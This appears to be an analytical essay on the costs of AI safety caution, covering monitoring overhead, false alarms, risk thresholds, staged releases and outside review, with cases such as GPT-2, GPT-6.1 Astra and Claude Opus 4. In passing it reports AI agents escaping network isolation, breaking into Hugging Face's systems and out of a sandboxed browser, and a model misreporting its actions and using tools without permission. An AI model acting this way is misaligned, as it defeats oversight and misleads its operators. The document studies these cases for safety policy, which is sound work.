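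Monitoring AI agents costs more than filtering conversations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, though this varies a lot by workload. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, then pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more and more computing. On $50 million of monitored work, a 20% overhead would be $10 million, while a filter with a 1% overhead would cost $500,000. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the company has to pay for it from its own budget.

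Only part of that overhead can be due to false alarms. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed its network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. The company wasted computing only when it monitored models that didn't need it, and it may never learn which models those were.

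### Researchers who need the dangerous answer

Some researchers need the information that a filter is meant to block. A vaccine researcher may ask how a virus evades the immune system, and someone defending a hospital network may need working attack code to test it. Under the example safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps making suspicious requests faces a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in extreme cases a report to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to open another account. For an honest researcher, being reported by mistake would be far worse than an unanswered question.

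Developers have responded by giving more access to some users they have vetted. Anthropic can exempt approved customers from its biology filters. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems, and it has a life sciences model called Rosalind. Both are limited to users who pass a review. The current version of Rosalind costs three times as much as the previous one, according to 日本時事新聞.

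Vetting lets people who would otherwise be refused apply for access and wait for a decision. This suits a large laboratory with a compliance office, but a student or a small company may have nobody to vouch for them. The developer can record how many people apply, how long they wait and how many it turns away, but not how many scientists never applied or switched to a less capable model after one refusal. To count those people, it would have to survey scientists, including some who have stopped using its products. Complaints on social media are a poor substitute for a survey because they come mostly from people who like to post.

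### Delays and security work

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, acknowledges that stricter safety requirements are slowing the company's releases. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and another before it is released to the public. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

OpenAI had already described some of the disruption in August. For two weeks, it stopped one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. Moving work to more secure systems took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many workloads had still not moved. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which suggests that the security work had interrupted that research too. From September 20 to October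 1, it again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

None of this shows the burden of a false alarm at OpenAI, because the main causes were real. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the September halt followed the agent's contact with the chatbot. But the episodes do show what a full response involves, and an equally serious response to a false alarm would be about as burdensome.

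OpenAI's new rules also favor pausing when the evidence is unclear. After the most urgent kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Suppose a run uses $50,000 of computing an hour and a false alert stops it for six hours. The idle computers would cost $300,000, and ten such alerts a year would cost $3 million. A company might gladly pay that to stop one real break-out.

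The loss from a delay is harder to estimate because a company's loss differs from society's. If a company loses $60 million in sales and its customers spend $50 million of that on a rival's model, most of the money has simply gone to another company. Customers lose whatever the delayed model would have done for them beyond the best model they could already use. That loss could be small for someone drafting letters and very large for a team whose drug project depended on the delayed model.

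### Safety staff and credibility

Moving safety staff can cost much more than their wages. Suppose a pessimistic test leads ten engineers, each paid $600,000 a year, to spend six months on safeguards against a danger that turns out not to exist. Their wages come to $3 million. If the work also delays by six months a repair that would have prevented 0.2 successful cyberattacks a year, the test has made the world more dangerous by adding 0.1 expected attacks. At $1 billion of damage per attack, that is $100 million in expected damage, more than thirty times the wages.

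A developer can estimate the value of the work that a false alarm postpones by listing the projects staff would otherwise have done and how much risk each would have removed. The estimate will be rough, but it is better than assuming the work was worthless, which is the effect of leaving it out.

False alarms can make people stop trusting a test, which is the concern behind Clymer and colleagues' warning about "crying wolf." This can happen even to a well-designed test. In the first invented example, 11.5% of the models that failed the test were dangerous, so the chance that ten failures in a row were all false alarms is 0.885^10, or about 29%. Managers who had paid for ten sets of safeguards and seen no danger might reasonably want to scrap the test, even though it was catching 99% of dangerous models.

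If a developer announces that a model is dangerous, each false alarm counts as an error, whereas "we could not rule out the danger" remains true even if the next test finds nothing. The developer should also keep a public record of each alarm and what it later learned, so that people can compare the actual false-alarm rate with the one it told them to expect. Even a rate of nine in ten need not alarm people who were told to expect it.

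### False alarms and early ones

A model may fail a pessimistic test several months before it or its successor could do the harm. A developer that responds to such an *early alarm* spends money too soon, but on something it was going to need.

Suppose safeguards cost $4 million a month and the developer starts them eight months before they are necessary. The early start adds $32 million in spending, but it also avoids a delay. If the developer had waited until the danger was certain, it would have had to hold back a release for three months while it built the safeguards. At $7 million a month, that delay would have cost $21 million, so the net cost of starting early is $11 million. If each month of delay cost more than about $10.7 million, starting early would have been cheaper.

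A false alarm brings no such saving. If the danger never arrives and the developer takes two years to notice, it has spent $96 million for nothing.

When the alarm is raised, nobody knows whether it is early or false. If the developer puts the chances at 70% early and 30% false, the expected cost is 0.7 × $11 million + 0.3 × $96 million, or about $36.5 million. Most of that comes from the possibility of a false alarm, even though it is less likely, because the spending continues for so long. If a better test after one year would expose a false alarm, the cost of a false alarm would halve to $48 million and the expected cost would fall to about $22 million. The expected saving of $14.4 million would pay for seven trials like the one in the last section.

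Two recent alarms at OpenAI were not false. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that the company began in December 2025 to plan as though new models could pose a "High" risk. Less than nine months later, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", in cybersecurity. At least for cybersecurity, the December assumption was less than nine months early, if it was early at all.

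The second alarm, on August 7, was the first warning about Astra. OpenAI extended its monitoring at once, 25 days before it confirmed the judgement. The model probably had most of the ability all along, so waiting for confirmation would have left it under weaker monitoring for those 25 days.

### Whether early use improves the safeguards

Another argument for starting early is that filters improve with use. Real traffic contains harmless requests that no designer would think to test, and each one wrongly blocked can become a training example. In the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer retrains on attacks too, collecting jailbreaks from its own filters, the internet and a bounty programme. Mistakes also do less harm while the model is still too weak to be dangerous.

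In the invented example, suppose that eight months of practice lowers the later running cost from $4 million a month to $3.5 million. The developer then saves $12 million over the next two years, slightly more than the $11 million that starting early cost it.

Anthropic's results fit the argument. It ran filters on live traffic as a precaution for Claude Opus 4 between the two generations of its classifiers, and refusals and computing use both fell steeply from one generation to the next. But the biggest cut in computing use came from a new design, which researchers might have found without live traffic. No company compared a team filtering real users' traffic with one working only in the laboratory, which would settle whether live traffic made the difference.

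A company that waits can also copy methods that others have paid to develop. Anthropic published its two-stage design, so a developer that starts today can skip the 23.7% version. Early use is therefore most valuable to the first companies that need a safeguard, and much less valuable to those that follow. The argument doesn't apply to an alarm about a danger that never comes, however good the filter has become.

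### GPT-2, a release that outsiders could later judge

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

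By then OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had found that people judged the model's writing fairly credible and that extremists could fine-tune it to produce propaganda. So the model had some of the ability OpenAI feared, but few people seem to have wanted to use it. This evidence is weak in one respect, because competent spammers don't disclose which software wrote their messages. Still, nothing since then suggests that everyone missed a large harm.

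The alarm over GPT-2 looks false for that model, but it was early for language models in general. From 2024, OpenAI reported shutting down covert influence campaigns that had used its later and much more capable models. Counting GPT-2 as a plain failure of caution therefore leaves out the part of the prediction that concerned later models.

The delay kept the full model from researchers for up to nine months and exposed OpenAI to the complaint that it had exaggerated the danger for publicity. It also gave less protection than its length suggests. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, which had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. Anyone determined to misuse such a model could have had one about two months before OpenAI released its own.

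The GPT-2 case provides little evidence about pessimistic tests in particular, because the model had not failed a test. OpenAI based its decision mainly on judgement about what people might do with the model. The case is still useful because OpenAI eventually released the model in stages, and people could observe what followed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that nobody can judge

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that in September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

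The fullest account is Zeff's (2026) *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, in The Wall Street Journal, which describes two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, says people had expected a major improvement in unassisted work, so that is roughly what users went without.

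News reports disagreed over whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model, which affects how much was lost. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that it would not release the model. A delay makes users wait, but a cancellation may also waste the computing used for training. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so users waited less than two months for a successor, and the training was not all wasted if OpenAI reused some of it.

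GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's December comparison. That supports OpenAI's belief that it could do better, but doesn't show how GPT-6.1 would have behaved in public use. It might have deleted files and misled thousands of customers, or users might have noticed its habits within a day and worked around them. The public never used GPT-6.1, so there are no incidents to count.

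The alarm may also have overstated the risk only slightly. OpenAI was testing for behaviour that users would meet directly, such as the model falsely reporting what it had done, so estimating the harm did not require a long chain of assumptions about an attacker. But the harm would also depend on how often the test situations arise in ordinary work.

If a company withholds every model that fails its tests, it will only see what happens to models that pass. Its records will contain missed dangers but no confirmed false alarms. The tests will therefore look too lenient even if they are far too strict, and each incident will seem to justify making them stricter.

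The company can partly correct for a test that overstates the problem by comparing the previous model's test results with its record in public use. Suppose the old model misreported its actions in 2% of test tasks and 0.1% of real ones, so the test overstated the problem by a factor of 20. If the new model scores 6% on the same test, the best guess for real use is 0.3%, or 30,000 misreported tasks in every ten million instead of 10,000. The company can then ask how much harm the additional 20,000 would do to its users. This estimate depends on the ratio staying the same, which is doubtful for a more persistent model that people would trust with longer tasks.

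Limited use gives better evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that the company had given to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The tests had been too optimistic, and the company would not have learned this if it had kept the model unused. Limited use could also reveal a false alarm, if staff used a model that had failed its tests and found few problems.

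*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. Customers who get access last have to wait, but early customers' use provides evidence about whether the caution is necessary. Employees and early customers are not typical users, though, and a rare failure may not appear until millions of people have the model.

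### Who pays and who is spared

Caution mostly burdens different people from those it protects. A biologist who is refused help or a customer waiting for a release loses out now. The people protected by a true alarm, such as a programmer whose project an agent would have attacked or anyone who would have caught a disease, may never have heard of the company. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore give too little weight to missed dangers, except where it expects lawsuits, regulation or public anger.

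Individual employees can face the opposite pressure. Someone who approves a model that later causes a disaster may lose their career, but hardly anyone will trace a cancelled research project back to the person who set a filter too strictly. We have no reason to expect the two pressures to balance. A company can at least ask the staff who approve releases to review refusals and delays as regularly as incidents.

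Competition affects both the harms and the benefits of a delay. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web. That may have been correct if Anthropic's safeguards were better. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model during the delay, the cautious company still suffers all the losses from waiting, and the public avoids very little harm.

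## Setting the threshold and revising a cautious decision

Once a developer knows roughly what a safeguard costs, including the cost to outsiders, it can work out how likely the harm must be to justify the safeguard. Let *C* be the safeguard's yearly cost, *L* the loss if the harm happens, *p* the chance of the harm in a year without the safeguard, and *r* the share of the risk that the safeguard removes.

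Without the safeguard, the expected yearly loss is pL. With it, the developer pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The safeguard is worth having if C + (1 − r)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p > C/(rL)

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the risk of a $10 billion loss. The threshold is $50 million divided by $5 billion, or 1%. A pessimistic test puts the yearly chance of the loss at 3%, and a realistic estimate puts it at 0.6%.

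| Size of the loss | Threshold | Net yearly gain from the safeguard at 3% | Net yearly gain at 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | −$20 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $14.95 billion | $2.95 billion |

The safeguard is worth having on either estimate if the loss is $1 trillion, but if the loss is $10 billion, it depends on the slack. Before spending anything to measure the slack, a developer can check whether it could change the decision by dividing the test's estimate by the threshold. The test would have to overstate the risk by a factor of more than 3 to change the decision for the $10 billion loss, and more than 300 for the $1 trillion loss.

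Slack can still matter for a very large loss if the developer can't afford every safeguard. At 0.6%, the safeguard against the $1 trillion loss prevents $60 of expected harm per dollar spent. The pessimistic test raises that estimate to $300, which ranks the safeguard above one that actually prevents $100 per dollar.

A developer who is unsure of *p* should use its average value, because an upper bound would make the rule stricter than intended.

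### What better evidence is worth

If the developer in the $10 billion example thinks 3% and 0.6% are equally likely, the average is 1.8%, which is above the threshold. It should therefore install the safeguard, for an expected net gain of $40 million a year. If it could learn the true figure first, it would skip the safeguard if the figure was 0.6%, and save $20 million. There is a 50% chance of that, so perfect information is worth $10 million, about five times what the laboratory trial of novices cost.

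Suppose, more realistically, that a trial gives the right answer only 90% of the time. After a reassuring result, there is still a 10% chance that the risk is 3%, so the average risk is 0.84%. The developer can then skip the safeguard and save an expected $8 million. It will get a reassuring result half the time, so the trial is worth $4 million.

If the trial is right only 80% of the time, the average after a reassuring result would be 1.08%. That is still above the threshold, so the developer would keep the safeguard whatever the trial found. The trial has to be right at least 83% of the time before it can change the decision.

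A trial's value also depends on how long the developer can use its result. If the 90% trial takes six months and the decision covers one year, the developer can use the result for only half the year. The trial's value then falls to $2 million, barely more than the cost of the laboratory trial. If the developer would otherwise keep the safeguard for three years, the same trial is worth about $10 million.

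### Three objections to the rule

The rule requires probabilities that may be impossible to justify. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave three reasons why it was still very unsure how much its models would help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic didn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much practical know-how matters, and the company could test only stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

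One response is to compare the worst mistakes instead of the averages. In the $10 billion example, installing the safeguard needlessly wastes $20 million, while wrongly leaving it out loses $100 million, so a developer who wants to avoid the larger mistake installs it. This method doesn't require judging how likely each of the two estimates is to be right, but it is easy to manipulate. If someone adds a scenario in which the chance of harm is 20%, the loss from wrongly leaving the safeguard out rises to $950 million, while installing it can never waste more than its $50 million price. Anyone who wants a safeguard can therefore justify it by imagining a bad enough scenario, so each scenario needs its own defence.

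When a harm has no obvious price, a developer can still work out what value its decision implies. Refusing the $50 million safeguard at a risk of 0.6% makes sense only if the developer values the loss at less than C/(rp), or about $16.7 billion. If the harm is 10,000 deaths, that is less than $1.7 million per life, while US regulators usually use figures above $10 million. This calculation doesn't help when no price would be sensible, as with people permanently losing control of AI systems. The developer could instead set a fixed limit on the probability of such a harm, but it would have to explain why it chose that limit and what it would give up to stay below it.

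The most serious objection to the rule is that it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so it would approve a release that earns a company $60 million and imposes $50 million of expected harm on strangers. Most people think that someone needs a better reason to endanger others than to endanger themselves. A developer could reflect this by counting harm to outsiders three times. This extra weight belongs in the threshold rather than the test. In the example, it would lower the threshold from 1% to 0.33% and make the safeguard worthwhile even at 0.6%.

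Outsiders currently have little say. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains in each risk report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

### How thresholds become miscalibrated

A developer can count the same caution twice, once in the test and once in the cut-off. Suppose it wants a safeguard to apply when the true risk reaches 1%. Its test overstates the risk by a factor of five, and it lowers the cut-off to 0.2% as a precaution. The safeguard then applies when the true risk is only 0.04%, which is 25 times stricter than the developer intended. The people who designed the test and the people who set the cut-off may each have added a reasonable factor of five without knowing about the other.

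Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer between a model's tested abilities and the danger level. A buffer allows for models improving between tests, but if the test is already much easier than the real danger, the buffer makes an early warning even earlier. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, because the science was too immature to support a precise figure. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it said could miss new risks or be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern".

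Developers also set cut-offs before anyone knows what a score means. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also twice revised its threshold for AI that automates research, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

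Two results in the February 2026 report show how little we can conclude from a cut-off. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was 2.53, and Anthropic had set the cut-off at 2.8, equivalent to a score of 70%. The group using the model was therefore 7 points below the cut-off, well within the margin of error. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, and nobody knows how a plan's score relates to the chance of a successful attack.

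In the other result, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks. A score below 0.6 would have shown that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The person who designed the tests chose that threshold by judgement. But when Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model, given better tools, could probably replace such a researcher within three months, none thought so. The failed test looks like a false alarm, though the staff work for the company and could be wrong.

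As models improve, many rule-out tests stop separating safe models from dangerous ones. On the Virology Capabilities Test, human experts score about 22%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, but the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 40%, and Anthropic had decided that Sonnet 3.7 didn't need the stricter protections. Anthropic now reports the score only to show the trend.

A developer can respond to a saturated test by writing a harder one, running a trial with people, or assuming that every new model has the ability. Anthropic has mostly made that assumption for biology. Any model about as capable as Claude Opus 4 gets the stricter protections by default, and the company saves its expensive planning trial for weaker models that might not need them. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, because the trial can still change the decision for the weaker models. But Anthropic never ran the trial on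 Opus 4.6 as a result, so nobody knows how much more that model would have helped.

### What happened after Claude Opus 4

Before it finished testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had decided to use the stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company made this decision after releasing Sonnet 3.7, whose results suggested that later models would soon approach the threshold. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them with practice.

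The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science education obtain, make or use a weapon of mass destruction. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic didn't apply the same caution to every new model. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time, had a ratio of only 1.70 in the planning trial and kept the ordinary protections.

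Nine months later, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors, and nobody has since settled whether Opus 4 needed the protections. The warning was early for Anthropic's models as a group, because the company concluded in 2026 that newer models had reached the threshold. Its current policy also commits it to keep or improve the protections, so the question about Opus 4 has lost most of its practical importance.

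The cost rule suggests why Anthropic never had to settle it. The February report quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a filter costs $50 million a year (an invented figure) and halves the risk of a loss that large, the threshold is about 1 in 160,000 a year. No trial with a few hundred volunteers could show that the risk is below that. With a loss of this size, being unable to rule out the risk is reason enough to install an affordable filter, and the developer will gain more by making the filter cheaper than by trying to prove it unnecessary.

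Anthropic did revise the details. According to its February report, it repeatedly changed the filters to make them stronger and cheaper, and usually ran a bounty programme before a major change. It gave less priority to reviewing conversations afterwards, because the results had rarely led to useful action. It also tightened exemptions, which large organisations now get for named employees instead of everyone. Anthropic (2026) considered the overall cost to the company reasonable.

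It was less successful at checking that the filters were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they were off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that the company raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered the gap, though not above "low". In the cost rule, a gap like this lowers *r*. If the safeguard in the $10 billion example had missed a fifth of the risk it was meant to cover, *r* would fall from 50% to 40% and the threshold would rise to 1.25%. More importantly, people would have had less protection than the developer thought. A cautious decision therefore needs regular checks that the safeguard is in place, as well as a review of whether it is needed.

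### What current policies do with doubt

Under the policy that applied to Opus 4, as Anthropic described it, the company had to apply stricter protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, partly because so many results fell into what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Taking precautions had worked inside the company, but it was less useful for persuading other companies and governments to act, because Anthropic couldn't tell them that the danger was real.

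The current version treats doubt differently for different dangers:

- For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic keeps its existing protections, so a new model doesn't have to fail a test to get them.
- For models that might sabotage their developers' work, the policy recommends that companies make a "strong argument" that this won't lead to a catastrophe. A simple argument may be enough while the risk is "merely plausible", but companies need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.
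- For AI that automates research, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that a model has reached it. An unresolved doubt therefore leaves the model below the threshold.

That last rule reverses the burden of proof that applied to Opus 4. It avoids false alarms from saturated tests, but a danger that is hard to measure could go unrecognised for longer. The news site gentic.news similarly criticises how Anthropic assesses the risk of new biological weapons, arguing that gaps in measurement make the company more likely to decide that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic has sometimes taken precautions anyway. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold for helping to develop new weapons, but added protections against that danger as well.

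Anthropic did something similar for automated research. In February, it explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its earlier threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it wanted (Anthropic, 2026). So it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. Writing a report is far less burdensome than delaying a model, so it is a reasonable response to a doubt the company can't resolve.

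OpenAI has repeatedly acted on possible risks before it was sure of them. NTI's *Risky Business* describes how the company classified ChatGPT Agent as "High" for biology as a precaution. OpenAI first warned about the model Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after concluding that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

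OpenAI resolved that doubt in 25 days, while Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4 lasted at least nine months. The main reason is probably that a company can safely test a model's actual hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of exploiting software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take over the computer it was running on. Nobody can test a biological weapon this way, so doubts about biology will usually last longer, and developers should expect to pay for the resulting precautions for longer.

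OpenAI's written rules are less clear than its actions. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the April 2025 version didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards were good enough, and had no detailed plan for responding to a model rated "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August 2026. In September, OpenAI said developers should have to document their case for safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. That would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

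Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, relied on early-warning tests designed so that a model would fail them before it became dangerous. When a model failed, the company would draw up a response plan. This creates a category for uncertain cases between "safe" and "dangerous", and gentic.news argues for such intermediate warning levels. An early warning is useful only if the plan sets out what the company will do next and by when, because otherwise a model can stay at the warning level indefinitely.

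### Releases that can and cannot be undone

How long a developer should wait for better evidence depends on whether it can undo the release. Suppose a new model would bring $40 million of benefits a year but add a yearly risk of a $10 billion loss. The chance of that loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.6% a year. The model would have an expected net benefit of $30 million a year at the lower risk and an expected net harm of $20 million a year at the higher one. A one-year trial would show which risk is correct, and people would use the model for five years.

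| Decision | First year | Each later year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release for good, without the trial | $5 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Wait for the trial, then decide | $0 | $15 million | $60 million |
| Release now, and withdraw if the trial goes badly | $5 million | $15 million | $65 million |

Releasing the model immediately is the best choice if the developer can withdraw it later. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should wait for the trial even though the average gain from release is positive, because the trial gives it a 50% chance of avoiding years of harm. Waiting becomes less attractive if the model will soon be out of date. With a useful life of two years, waiting is worth $15 million and releasing the model permanently now is worth $10 million. With a useful life of 18 months, the two choices would be equally good.

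Releasing a model is only partly reversible, even when it runs on the company's own servers. The company can turn a filter back on in minutes, but it can't take back answers the model has already given. If one conversation could give an attacker most of what they need, the company should treat the release as irreversible. Anthropic expects attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would make quick correction more useful, but it acknowledges that it isn't sure.

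A safeguard is usually easier to remove than harm is to undo. In the first example, keeping an unnecessary safeguard for another six months wastes $10 million, while going without a necessary one for six months loses an expected $50 million. So the developer should normally keep the safeguard while a trial is running.

### Writing the revision into the decision

A temporary precaution can easily become permanent because nobody has the job of ending it. When a developer adopts a safeguard because it is unsure about a risk, it should set a date by which someone must decide whether to keep the safeguard. It should also decide in advance what happens if that person misses the date. In that case, the safeguard should stay if the possible harm is as severe as a pandemic, but it can lapse if the harm is small and reversible. Anthropic could time these decisions to its regular risk reports.

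The developer should also name the test that would change its mind. When Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might later remove the protections on Opus 4, it didn't say which test would determine whether to remove them or when it would decide. Without a named test, outsiders can't tell whether a precaution is still under review.

Righetti, of METR, wants companies to think in advance about which results would require safeguards. In the February report, Anthropic does part of this for the risk that a model might sabotage its developers' work. It lists findings that would make it doubt its conclusion that the risk is low. One is a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 on any of the sabotage tests. Another is an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. These are specific enough for an outsider to check. But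 all the listed findings are reasons to worry more, so following the list could only make a developer stricter.

A complete rule works in both directions. For the $10 billion example, the developer might commit to the following before the trial begins:

- If the whole of the trial's 90% range for the yearly risk is below 1%, it will lift the safeguard.
- If the range includes 1%, it will keep the safeguard and decide whether another trial is worth the money.
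- If the whole range is above 1%, it will keep the safeguard and look for a stronger one.

This rule is cautious, because it keeps the safeguard in some cases where the average risk is below the threshold.

The developer should also set the number of trials in advance. Suppose each trial has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A developer that repeats the trial until the model is cleared has a 41% chance of wrongly clearing it within five independent trials. The developer can prevent this by counting all the results together.

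### Why outsiders should check the slack

A developer that wants to release a model has a strong motive to find that a test the model failed was too strict. It may do so honestly, because most tests contain errors and the staff will look hardest for them after a bad result. But if they examine only the failures, they will correct the errors that caused false alarms and leave the ones that hid dangers. After several rounds, the tests will be too lenient, even if every correction was right. An outside reviewer can guard against this by examining some of the passes just as closely.

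Under Anthropic's policy, such reviewers should know how tests can mislead, have no financial interest in the company and not depend on its approval. Anthropic gives them a nearly complete version of the risk report and asks them to publish their views within 30 days. But it must arrange a full review only if the public report leaves out important information and Anthropic has concluded that the model crossed the automated research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly places a model below the threshold, this requirement doesn't apply, although a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at any time. Reviewers can publicly disagree with Anthropic but can't block a release.

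The first reviews have been useful. METR, with access to some unpublished material, examined Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review did not find that the risk was high, but the lack of support matters because the tests that once ruled out the danger no longer could. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction, because its best tests had saturated.

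MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. It found that most of the case depended on people who worked with the model and judged that its strategy, ideas and technical advice weren't good enough. These judgements may be more realistic than automated tests, but outsiders can't easily repeat them. Reviewers therefore need the transcripts and grading rules as well as the conclusions. They also need the cut-offs, which METR didn't get when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

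Like staff who approve releases, outside reviewers may lean towards caution because people blame them for disasters but rarely for delays. A developer can reduce this bias by asking reviewers to estimate the risk, with a range, as well as list weaknesses. It can then compare their estimates with later evidence.

### A checklist for reviewers

| Question | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Which attackers, or which behaviour by the model, does the developer expect? | It wrote the description after seeing the results. |
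| Does the test cover every plausible route to the harm? | It is strict about one route and leaves out another. |
| How often does the test fail models that are known to be acceptable? | Nobody has measured this, or every recent model fails. |
| Which inputs are cautious, and by how much? | The developer has added caution to both the test and the cut-off. |
| What evidence supports the estimate of slack? | The developer borrowed the figure from another danger or an older model. |
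| What does the safeguard cost, and who pays? | The estimate includes only the developer's own costs. |
| What threshold follows from those costs and the size of the loss? | The cut-off is a round number that nobody can explain. |
| Would any plausible amount of slack change the decision? | The developer is paying for a trial that can't affect what it does. |
| Can the developer undo the release, and how quickly? | It plans to publish the weights before the evidence arrives. |
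| Is the safeguard running everywhere it should be? | Nobody has checked since the launch. |
| Which result would lift the safeguard, which would tighten it, and when will someone decide? | The developer has no date, or a rule that works in only one direction. |
| Has anyone examined the passes as closely as the failures? | Every correction so far has made the model look safer. |
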